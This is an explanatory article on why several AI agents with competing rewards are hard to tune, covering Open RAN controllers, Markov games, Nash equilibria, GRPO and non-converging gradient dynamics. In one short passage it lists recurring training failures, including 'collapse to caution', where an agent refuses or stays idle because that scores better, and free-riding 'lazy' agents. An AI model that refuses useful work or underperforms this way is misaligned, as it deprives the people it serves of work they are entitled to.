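# Why it is hard to tune several AI agents with competing objectives

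## What are these agents, and how can their objectives compete?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Engineers now use several agents on the same system, such as a mobile network or a software project divided among several large language models (LLMs). An agent that works well alone can still cause problems when it works alongside others, because their goals may compete, so that progress on one often slows or reverses progress on another. Tuning these agents means adjusting their behaviour, usually by further training, until the whole system does what its operator wants. Research on the problem draws on game theory and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trying actions and receiving scores for the results.

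### One network, two agents

In a mobile network, for example, the base stations and the computers attached to them have many settings that need constant adjustment as traffic rises and falls. Under the Open RAN standards, operators can install independent control programs to make these adjustments. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) describes a slower type, the rApp, which works in cycles longer than one second, and a faster type, the xApp, which works in cycles between 10 milliseconds and one second. These cycles are too short for a person to approve each decision.

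One agent may have to keep delays low while another has to save energy. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) simulates a network with such a pair. One program raises the processor speed of the network's servers so that queues drain sooner, and the other lowers it when delay and demand allow.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An engineer could write one by hand ("raise the speed when more than a hundred tasks are waiting"), but a learned policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of the system, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training then adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that earns more reward. The delay agent's reward might be the negative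 of the average delay, and the energy agent's the negative of the power consumption. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

Nobody has to tell the agent how to reach its goal, which is much of the method's appeal. But this also means that anything the reward leaves out doesn't affect training. A delay agent with the reward above will run the servers at full speed all night, even if that reduces delay by only a millisecond.

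Two agents that adjust the same setting do not necessarily conflict, however. *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos et al., 2026) defines agents as incompatible only if no state of the network falls within every agent's acceptable range. That test suits agents that have such a range. An agent that maximises a reward has none unless its designers build one in, so it keeps seeking a higher reward after a person would have stopped.

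### Three cases

Competing objectives can enter a system in three quite different ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

A single agent may have several rewards. One program could run the whole network and be rewarded for both low delay and low energy use, typically through a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a reasoning language model with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when training its successor, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance dropped slightly. This competition was mild and took place within one model, with no other learner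 involved.

Several agents may instead share one reward. The operator computes a single score for the network and gives it to both programs, so their goals cannot conflict. Coordination is still hard, and so is working out which program's action earned the score.

Or several agents may have conflicting rewards, as when the delay agent is rewarded only for reducing delay and the energy agent only for reducing power use. At the extreme, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. The objectives in most engineering problems conflict less than that. For example, an outage that sends customers to a competitor hurts the owners of both the delay agent and the energy agent.

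A designer who sets the reward weights for a single agent decides how much delay to accept for each kilowatt saved. When separate agents have separate rewards, nobody makes that decision, and the balance between delay and power results from how the agents respond to each other.

### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

The standard mathematical description of several learners in one environment is the Markov game. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into the field in 1994. His complaint was that the usual theory assumes a stationary environment, and therefore one without other adaptive agents. A Markov game consists of

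- a set of states (for the network: queues, traffic, current settings);
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the actions of all the agents together;
- a reward function for each agent;
- a discount factor γ.

All three cases fit this description. With one agent, the game reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem, with any multiple rewards combined into one number. Several agents form a team if their reward functions are all identical, but their goals may conflict if the functions differ.

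Because the next state depends on everyone's action, how well a policy performs depends on the other agents' policies. Littman showed this with a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained one player against an opponent that moved at random, using Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The player won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. He then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the first player won no games. Q-learning looks for a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence, much as someone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who plays paper.

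If "the best policy" depends on the other agents, learning needs a different target. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, write V₁(π₁, π₂) for the total discounted reward that agent 1 can expect. The pair is an equilibrium if, from every state,

V₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁′, π₂) for every alternative π₁′,

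and the same holds for agent 2 with the roles exchanged. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that an equilibrium always exists in discounted games with finitely many states and actions, but that there may be more than one.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Let the delay agent now control only the server speed. The energy agent decides whether to switch off a lightly loaded cell, which is how the energy-saving program in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) works. Take these invented figures:

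| Server speed | Lightly loaded cell | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | On | 20 ms | 10 kW |
| Fast | On | 15 ms | 14 kW |
| Normal | Off | 30 ms | 7 kW |
| Fast | Off | 25 ms | 11 kW |

The delay agent picks the fast setting because it cuts delay by 5 ms whatever the energy agent does. The energy agent switches the cell off because that saves 3 kW whatever the delay agent does. They end up with 25 ms and 11 kW, and neither can improve its own figure by changing only its own setting. Both would do better with normal speed and the cell on, at 20 ms and 10 kW. Each agent has optimised its own reward correctly, so more training of the same kind will not change the result. The agents no longer control the same setting, but they still conflict through their effects on the network.

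### How a language model becomes an agent

In the simplest kind of training, an LLM receives one prompt and gives one text response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the agentic setting, where the model acts over many steps in an environment that it sees only in part. Some of its output is ordinary text, and some is structured commands, such as a search query or a move in a game, which the surrounding software recognises and carries out. The result comes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. The LLM serves as the policy in this loop.

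An LLM-based controller is an agent of this kind that sets the controls of a technical system. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, built such controllers for a small greenhouse, a box about half a metre wide with a heater and a fan. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the target temperature, the current temperature and the outside temperature in a few sentences of plain English. The model returned a heater setting, a choice of fan on or off, and reasons for its choices. In one version of the prompt, the only goal was to match the target exactly. In another, the first priority was to use the fan as little as possible, and accuracy came second. With the second prompt, the controllers ran the fan less, and several tracked a falling target less accurately because the fan is the main means of cooling.

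So a sentence in a prompt can trade one objective for another, but only loosely. "First priority" does not specify how many degrees of error a minute of fan time is worth, so the model has to fill that in.

Fine-tuning further trains a working model to change how it behaves. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to reproduce them. Good examples are costly to obtain, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues find that agents trained this way tend to repeat fixed patterns of tool use and handle errors poorly if the examples did not cover them. Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example responses, only a way to score the model's own. Developers often alternate the two methods. To train R1, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand example conversations, applied reinforcement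 learning, returned to supervised fine-tuning with a broader set of tasks, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

The choice of tuning method matters a good deal when objectives compete, because it determines how the balance between them is specified. A prompt states the balance in words. Supervised fine-tuning leaves it implicit in the selection of examples, so it may not have been chosen deliberately. Reinforcement learning requires somebody to express it as a number, which at least makes it explicit, and then optimizes the agent strongly for that number.

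### Learning from scored attempts

Most reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs uses some form of policy gradient. The model attempts a task and receives a score. Training then adjusts the weights to make the choices in that attempt more likely if the score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The difference between the score and the baseline, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update.

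The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the dominant method for LLMs, trains a second neural network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt competes with the others in its group:

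A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here R is the reward of one attempt and A is its advantage. Suppose an LLM-based controller faces the same network state four times, and its four proposals earn rewards of 10, 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 5, and the differences from it are +5, −1, −1 and −3. Their squares are 25, 1, 1 and 9, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3. This average divides by the number of attempts, the convention written out in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing each difference by 3 gives advantages of +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Training makes the proposal that scored 10 more likely, the two that scored 4 slightly less likely, and the one that scored 2 clearly less likely.

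Each advantage depends on how a proposal's reward compares with the others in its group. Multiplying all four rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation also grow tenfold. A proposal that scored 4 gets a negative advantage here but would get a positive one in a group of 1s and 2s. If all four proposals score the same, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) attributes this problem to tasks that are too easy or too hard and to models whose attempts have become too alike. Larger groups make such ties less likely. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.

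GRPO was a method for training one model with one score per attempt, but it has since spread to teams. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found that most of the multi-agent training papers he collected used it by default, although normalising rewards within a group can become unstable once several agents learn together. Teams of LLMs also fit the model of a Markov game less neatly, because their actions are free text and a policy can decide how many agents there are. Moonshot, another Chinese company, has described training a coordinating model that can start up to a hundred sub-agents.

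Four failures recur when people tune agents in these ways. In endless adjustment, the agents keep changing their policies in response to one another and never settle. In domination, one reward drives the training and the others have little effect. In free-riding, one team member, called a lazy agent, contributes almost nothing while the others do the work. In collapse to caution, an agent avoids useful actions because inaction or refusal scores better. Domination can occur with a single agent, but free-riding requires a team, so an experiment on one may teach us little about the other.

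## Why does learning fail to settle when several agents learn at once?

A single agent in an unchanging environment can rely on its past results. If normal server speed kept the queues short last week, it will probably do so again. When other agents are learning in the same system, last week's result also depended on their behavior, which has since changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem.

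### A target that moves

In the earlier network example, a delay agent sets the server speed and an energy agent decides whether to switch off a lightly loaded cell. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Both agents run the network with their current policies and record the results.
2. Each agent calculates from its record which change of policy would have earned it more reward. The record contains the partner's old behaviour, so the calculation takes that behaviour for granted.
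3. Both agents change their policies.
4. Each agent now has a partner that its update did not allow for. The update may bring less reward than calculated, or even a loss.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) writes down the transition rule as one agent experiences it. For two agents it is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | s), summed over the partner's actions a₂.

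The partner's policy π₂ changes while the network's own rule P stays fixed. Suppose normal server speed keeps the queue short 90% of the time with the cell on and 50% of the time with it off. While the energy agent switches the cell off in 20% of cases, normal speed keeps the queue short 82% of the time. Once the energy agent has learned to switch it off in 80% of cases, that falls to 58%, although the servers have not changed. So an agent's expected reward can fall while its own policy stays the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out.

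Old data also goes stale when the other agents keep learning. Many methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly because new experience is hard to collect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that these records come from a combination of policies that no longer exists, so an agent would have to correct for the others' changes as well as its own. Treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed.

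The environment can also change by itself, as *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and an operator may revise the rewards. But a learning partner adapts to an agent's latest policy, which traffic, for example, usually does not.

### The smallest example

Noise and scarce data make the problem worse, but they don't cause it. It appears even with two agents that control one number each and have perfect information. Agent 1 sets x and tries to make the product xy as small as possible. Agent 2 sets y and tries to make it as large as possible. Each follows the slope of xy in its own direction, which is y for agent 1 and x for agent 2. With a step size η, the simultaneous updates are

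x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). If y is zero, the product is zero whatever agent 1 does, and the same holds for agent 2 if x is zero.

Start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1. Agent 1 has a slope of zero and stays put, while agent 2 raises y to 0.1. The next points are (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). The pair is circling the equilibrium, and squaring and adding the two updates shows that the circle widens:

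x_new² + y_new² = (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01 and the distance itself by the square root of that, about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance has grown about 1.6-fold, and after 1,000 steps about 145-fold. A smaller step only slows the growth. With η = 0.01, the agents need 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle as in 100 of the larger steps, and the distance still grows by 5%. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the updates diverge for any learning rate.

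*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses the same example to compare update rules. The paper studies image generators in which one neural network produces pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so these two learners also have opposed goals.

With alternating updates, agent 2 moves after agent 1 and uses the new x. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the agents travel around a slightly flattened circle. If they start at (1, 0), their distance from the equilibrium always stays between 0.98 and 1.03, so they never reach it.

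With look-ahead updates, both agents first work out where an ordinary step would take them and measure the slopes there. They then take the real step from their original position, using those slopes. From (1, 0), the look-ahead point is (1, 0.1). Agent 1's slope there is 0.1 instead of zero, so it lowers x immediately, and the pair moves to (0.99, 0.1). Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, here 0.9901, so the agents spiral inwards.

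Look-ahead updates need two slope calculations per step. The optimistic update avoids the second by guessing that the next slope will be twice the current slope minus the previous one. It does as well as look-ahead on this example.

| Update rule | Slope calculations per agent and step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
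| Look-ahead | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

The alternating agents never reach the equilibrium, but the average of all the points they visit approaches it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) shows that, for games of this type whose equilibrium uses every action, the error of this average falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. But a system runs its agents' current policies, not their average, and averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally average their behaviour. An engineer therefore usually needs the last policies to be good.

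### One surface or several

When a program learns a single objective, gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce one loss. It may stop at a poor solution, but with small enough steps it can't return to weights it has left, because the loss keeps falling. Two agents with different objectives have no single loss that they both reduce. In the xy game with very small steps, they return to their starting point after each cycle, even though each agent calculated that every step it took would improve its own score.

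Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, made this precise. They put every agent's slopes, each taken in that agent's own parameters, into one list ξ. The Jacobian J is the table that records how each entry of ξ changes with each parameter. Like any square matrix, it splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

J = S + A, with S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

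The symmetric part S of J behaves like the slopes of a single surface, and the antisymmetric part A makes the agents rotate. With one objective, A is always zero because the order of second derivatives doesn't matter. In the xy game, ξ is (y, −x) and the rows of J are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). S is therefore zero, so nothing pulls the agents towards the equilibrium.

Most games mix the two parts. Suppose each agent in the xy game also has a small penalty for leaving zero, cx²/2 for agent 1 and cy²/2 for agent 2. The penalties pull both agents toward zero, and each simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − ηc)² + η². The agents converge, but only if the step size η is below 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.01, η must stay below about 0.02. Letcher and colleagues name this need for tiny steps as one of three problems with gradient methods in games. The second is the cycling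 itself, and the third is that nobody can measure progress without a single objective, since an agent's reward may drop because it got worse or because its opponent got better.

### Policy gradients in linear-quadratic games

The xy game has no states and no policies in the usual sense. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the same trouble appears in a standard control problem. In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the current state and all the agents' controls. Each agent tries to minimize a loss that grows with the square of the state and of its own control effort. Its policy is a table of numbers K that turns the state z into a control u = −Kz.

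In linear quadratic problems with one agent, policy gradient reliably finds the optimum. For two agents whose costs are exactly opposed, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* that a nested form of policy gradient reaches the Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues studied the general-sum case, in which the costs need be neither identical nor opposed, and found that policy gradient is not guaranteed to converge, even when the agents start very close to an equilibrium.

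They also proved that all the agents' slopes are zero at once only at a Nash equilibrium, so false solutions don't explain the failure. But the equilibrium may be a saddle, which attracts the agents along some directions and repels them along others. Suppose agent 1 tries to set x to −2y and agent 2 tries to set y to −2x, each minimizing half its squared error. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). At (0.01, −0.01), agent 1's target is 0.02 and agent 2's is −0.02. As each agent moves towards its target, it pushes the other's target further away. With a step of 0.1, both settings move 10% further from zero each round.

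Mazumdar and colleagues measured how common such equilibria are in randomly generated two-agent games, each with a state of two numbers and two policy parameters per agent. They sampled 1,000 games for each choice of cost and control settings. Depending on the settings, between none and about 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient would almost surely avoid. In two of these games, they started both agents within 0.25 of the equilibrium. The agents moved away and settled into a repeating cycle, and their average policy did not match the equilibrium either. Such cycles can occur with arbitrarily small steps, so tuning the step size will not reliably remove them. The 25% comes from one small family of random games and is not an estimate of how often real systems fail, but the experiments show that learning can fail to settle even without neural networks or noisy data.

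*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) contrasts this negative result with a positive one for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's behaviour. Random noise helps this method. It reaches an equilibrium from any start when the task has a fixed length and random disturbances persist, but without them it may fail unless engineers choose the starting policies and step sizes carefully. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) obtains convergence by adding a relative-entropy term to each agent's cost, which penalises departures from a reference distribution of actions. The agents then reach an equilibrium of the altered game, which need not be one of the original.

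### Where convergence holds

The most useful class of well-behaved games is that of potential games. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea to games with states. A Markov game is a potential game if a single function Φ of all the policies satisfies, for every agent i and every change from πᵢ′ to πᵢ by that agent alone,

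Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies, and the equation must hold from every starting state. When an agent gains by changing its own policy, Φ rises by the same amount, so independent learners are in effect all increasing the same function. The simplest case is a team with a single shared reward, where Φ equals that reward.

The delay and energy agents in the previous section's four-row table are also playing a potential game. If Φ is 0 for normal speed with the cell on, the gains of 5 ms and 3 kW make it 5 for fast and on, 3 for normal and off, and 8 for fast and off. Learning will settle at fast and off, where Φ is highest. Both agents are worse off there than at normal and on, which is possible because Φ measures each agent's incentive to change and not the value of the outcome.

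Leonardos and colleagues proved that agents in such a game can all run policy gradient at once and reach an ε-approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. This takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples, so halving ε multiplies the bounds by 4 and 64 respectively. These games are also hard to recognise by eye. Every state can be a potential game without the whole game being one, because today's actions change which state comes next.

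Real systems will rarely satisfy the equation exactly. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) allows an error of up to α and assumes each agent sees only its own costs. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the average distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors and a remainder that depends on α and other fixed errors. If they update at every step of a running system, the guaranteed rate drops to T^(−2/15). Halving the shrinking part of the bound takes 16 times as much experience in the first case and about 180 times as much in the second. These are worst-case bounds, but they suggest that guarantees are much harder to prove for agents that learn while in service. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026)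 uses a similar near-potential approach for linear-quadratic games.

Two-player zero-sum games, where the agents' goals are exactly opposed, are also tractable with the right update rule. Optimistic and look-ahead methods bring the final policies to equilibrium, not just the average of the policies over training. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that the best achievable speed is still not fully understood, even when the payoff is as simple as xy. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends the optimistic method to harmonic games, a class with conflicting interests that is a counterpart to potential games. "Linear" in the title means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

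Many engineering problems involve goals that are neither fully shared nor fully opposed, and the guarantees for these are weaker. In *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved that agents that start near a suitably stable equilibrium will reach it with high probability. If the equilibrium prescribes a single action in each state, a slightly modified method reaches it after finitely many updates. The saddles of Mazumdar and colleagues fail the stability condition, so the two results do not conflict. But engineers seldom know in advance whether the agents are starting close enough to such an equilibrium.

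*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that for some games no learning rule converges to exactly the Nash equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) has since narrowed that claim, because the proof relied on a game with exact coincidences among its payoffs and on a strict definition of convergence. Games without such coincidences have convergent rules, such as "choose an equilibrium and move straight towards it". But agents must find the equilibrium before they can follow this rule, and computer scientists have good reason to think that no fast method for finding it exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every universally convergent rule has steps that are too hard to compute, unless finding equilibria is easy after all. This conjecture is unproven, but nobody has found a practical rule that works in all games in seven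 decades.

Some researchers no longer treat cycles as a malfunction. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces the view that cycling is one of the basic outcomes of learning, and that a stable cycle may predict behaviour better than an unstable equilibrium does. Others accept a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Under a broad family of "no-regret" learning rules, the average play in any finite game approaches these equilibria, though individual policies may keep changing throughout.

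### Critics that see every agent

The most common practical remedy, centralised training, gives the learning algorithm more information. It uses a critic, a neural network that predicts future reward, like the second network in PPO. During training, the critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents, while each policy receives only what its agent will see in operation. After training, the engineers discard the critic and the agents act separately. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) describes this arrangement as a response to non-stationarity.

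Suppose the queue grows after the delay agent chooses normal speed, because the energy agent has just switched off the cell. A critic with information about only the delay agent would attribute the long queue to normal speed. A central critic can learn that normal speed works well with the cell on and badly with it off, which stays true when the energy agent changes its policy. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the problem is worse the less agents know of each other's policies. The central critic's extra information therefore addresses a cause of the problem.

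A central critic does not address the rotation. Both agents in the xy game already have exact slopes, the most a perfect critic could supply, and they still spiral outwards. Garrido-Merchán accordingly lists central critics as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence for teams with a shared reward. If rewards conflict, each agent also needs a critic for its own reward.

A central critic also has practical drawbacks. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents: ten agents with five settings each have about 9.8 million combinations, and training will try few of them. Somebody also has to collect every agent's observations in one place, which may be difficult when the agents come from different suppliers. Even so, Zhang counts centralised training among the classical tools that inform research on LLM teams.

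### Taking turns and learning at different speeds

If only one agent learns at a time, its partners stay fixed during its update. When the team shares one reward, each update is then guaranteed to raise the team's score or leave it unchanged, so the team cannot cycle between policies. Li and Azizan build on this to train teams under shared safety limits, and prove that in finite problems the process ends at policies that no agent can improve alone without breaking a limit.

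The argument fails when rewards conflict, because one agent's improvement may undo another's. If the agents take turns in the xy game, they loop instead of spiraling outward, but only up to a maximum step size. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) derives this maximum from how strongly the two agents affect each other. In the saddle example, the agents move away from the equilibrium whether or not they take turns.

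Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, studied agents that take turns updating in games where an agent's slope is zero only when it has found its best reply to the others. Under further conditions, the agents converge to an equilibrium, but the speed varies greatly. In two test games that both met the basic condition, the error fell by a constant factor per step in one and much more slowly in the other. Chao and Etesami also designed modified updates for games where the ordinary ones do not reach an equilibrium.

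*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) found that alternating updates, where agents take turns, converge in more cases than simultaneous updates and usually do so faster. But alternating updates have to run in sequence, while simultaneous updates can run in parallel on separate machines. For ten large models, one full round of turns could take ten times as long as one simultaneous update.

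A compromise is to let all the agents learn at once but at different speeds. If one learns much faster than the other, it stays close to its best reply, so the slow agent gets predictable responses. This works only if the fast agent can catch up with its best reply. In the xy game it never does, because for any positive x a larger y is better, and unequal step sizes only slow the spiral. If agent 2 also has a penalty of y²/2, its best reply becomes y = x. A fast agent 2 stays near that reply, which gives agent 1 a slope of about x and leads it straight to zero.

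Zhang, Yang and Başar's nested method takes this to the extreme by letting one agent finish its reply before the other moves. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence for a similar leader-follower method. Both results concern two agents with exactly opposed costs, and Letcher and colleagues expect two-speed methods to scale badly with the number of players. If each of five agents had to learn ten times faster than the next, the fastest would need 10,000 updates for every one by the slowest. An engineer who appoints a leader may also be favouring that agent's goal, since, as Garrido-Merchán notes, an agent that can credibly commit to a policy first gets at least its equilibrium reward.

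### Smaller changes and better predictions

Another approach limits how far any policy may move in one update. In a one-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, if a partner shifts 5% of its probability to different actions, the expected reward of any action changes by at most 0.05. Over many steps the effects can accumulate, since a different action now leads to different states later. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a similar bound on how much policy changes in one group of agents affect everyone outside the group.

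Such limits keep recent data usable for longer and make sudden collapses less likely, but they also slow useful changes. They can't turn a rotation into a descent, as the smaller step in the xy game showed. Li and Azizan describe an earlier method with strict limits that guarantees a team steady improvement at each update, but there is no proof that its policies settle.

The last approach is to predict what the other learner will do. Look-ahead and optimistic updates make a crude prediction by estimating how the slopes will change. Opponent-aware learning also accounts for the effect of an agent's own choice on what the other agent learns next. In the xy game, agent 2 will move from y to y + ηx, so agent 1 minimises x(y + ηx) instead of xy. Its slope becomes y + 2ηx, and the new term pulls x towards zero. If agent 2 makes the corresponding adjustment, 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance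 to about 0.22.

The best-known method of this type is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An agent using it needs its partner's objective and learning rule, or good estimates of them. A more basic drawback, which Letcher and colleagues point out, is that LOLA moves the points where learning settles, so it can miss the stable equilibria of the original game. That may be acceptable if the new settling point is better for everyone, but the agents are then no longer solving the problem the engineers set them.

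Letcher and colleagues' own method, symplectic gradient adjustment, is designed to keep the resting points where they are. It adds a correction, Aᵀξ, to the slopes, calculated from the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. In the xy game the correction is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium, so subtracting it moves both agents toward the equilibrium. With full weight on the correction and a step of 0.1, the distance drops to about 0.14 in 20 steps. In a harder test, a pair of competing networks had to reproduce data that fell into 16 clusters. Simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly. The correction takes about as much computation as two more passes through the networks, and calculating it requires access to every agent's objective and parameters.

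## Why can competing rewards not simply be added together?

Many of the problems so far arose because each agent had its own reward. An operator could avoid them by giving all the agents one common reward, or by replacing them with a single agent. But the operator then has to combine the competing goals into one number, usually as a weighted sum.

This works well in the delay and energy example. A single agent can minimise the delay in milliseconds plus w times the power in kilowatts, where w is the extra delay the operator would accept to save one kilowatt. The two separate agents ended up with fast servers and the cell off. The single agent never chooses that, because normal speed with the cell on gives less delay and uses less power. It chooses fast servers with the cell on if w is below 1.25, normal speed with the cell on if w is between 1.25 and 3.33, and normal speed with the cell off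 if w is above 3.33.

### Compromises that no weights select

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would improve one objective without worsening another. Of the four network settings, all but fast servers with the cell off are Pareto optimal. If every weight is positive, the outcome with the best weighted sum is always Pareto optimal, but some Pareto optimal outcomes are not best under any weights.

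Suppose an agent can follow three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. The balanced policy is Pareto optimal, because switching to either of the others loses 4 points on one objective. If the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5 and beats the balanced one. If the balanced policy scored (6, 6) instead, it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task where, for the same reason, no weighted sum selects the desired compromise.

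One could reply that the (4, 4) policy is unnecessary, because an agent that follows each extreme policy half the time averages (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that weighted sums can find every Pareto optimal policy if policies may randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, an optimal policy never needs to mix more than K policies that don't randomise.

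That reply is incomplete, though, because training on the sum gives the agent no reason to settle on half and half. At equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them total 5, and at any other weights one extreme has the highest total. Somebody therefore has to set the mixture separately.

High average scores may also be the wrong goal. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) contrasts a commuter with a patient. The commuter wants to spend less time travelling overall and can tolerate a rare day when an accident makes the car very slow. The patient has to weigh a cure against side effects, and cares about one outcome, not the average over all patients. Suppose a run is only as useful as the lower of its two scores. The alternating agent gets 5 if this rule is applied to its average scores, but 0 if it is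 applied to each run, because every run has a zero in it. The (4, 4) policy gets 4 each time. Alternation is therefore unacceptable when every run has to be tolerable, as in a mobile network that must not drop calls every other hour.

Training on the lower of the two scores instead of their sum is difficult because standard reinforcement learning relies on splitting the total reward into a sum over steps. The lower of two totals does not split this way, because the value of the next step depends on what the agent has already collected. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) that the best policy may then have to randomise or change over time, and that standard methods no longer apply. This obstacle largely disappears for an LLM that writes one response and gets all its scores at the end.

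### How one reward comes to dominate

Even if the weighted sum has its maximum in the right place, training may not reach it. The simplest cause is a mismatch in scale between the reward terms. If the operator sets w to 2 and an engineer then logs delay in seconds instead of milliseconds, the delay term shrinks to a thousandth of its size, and the agent minimises power alone.

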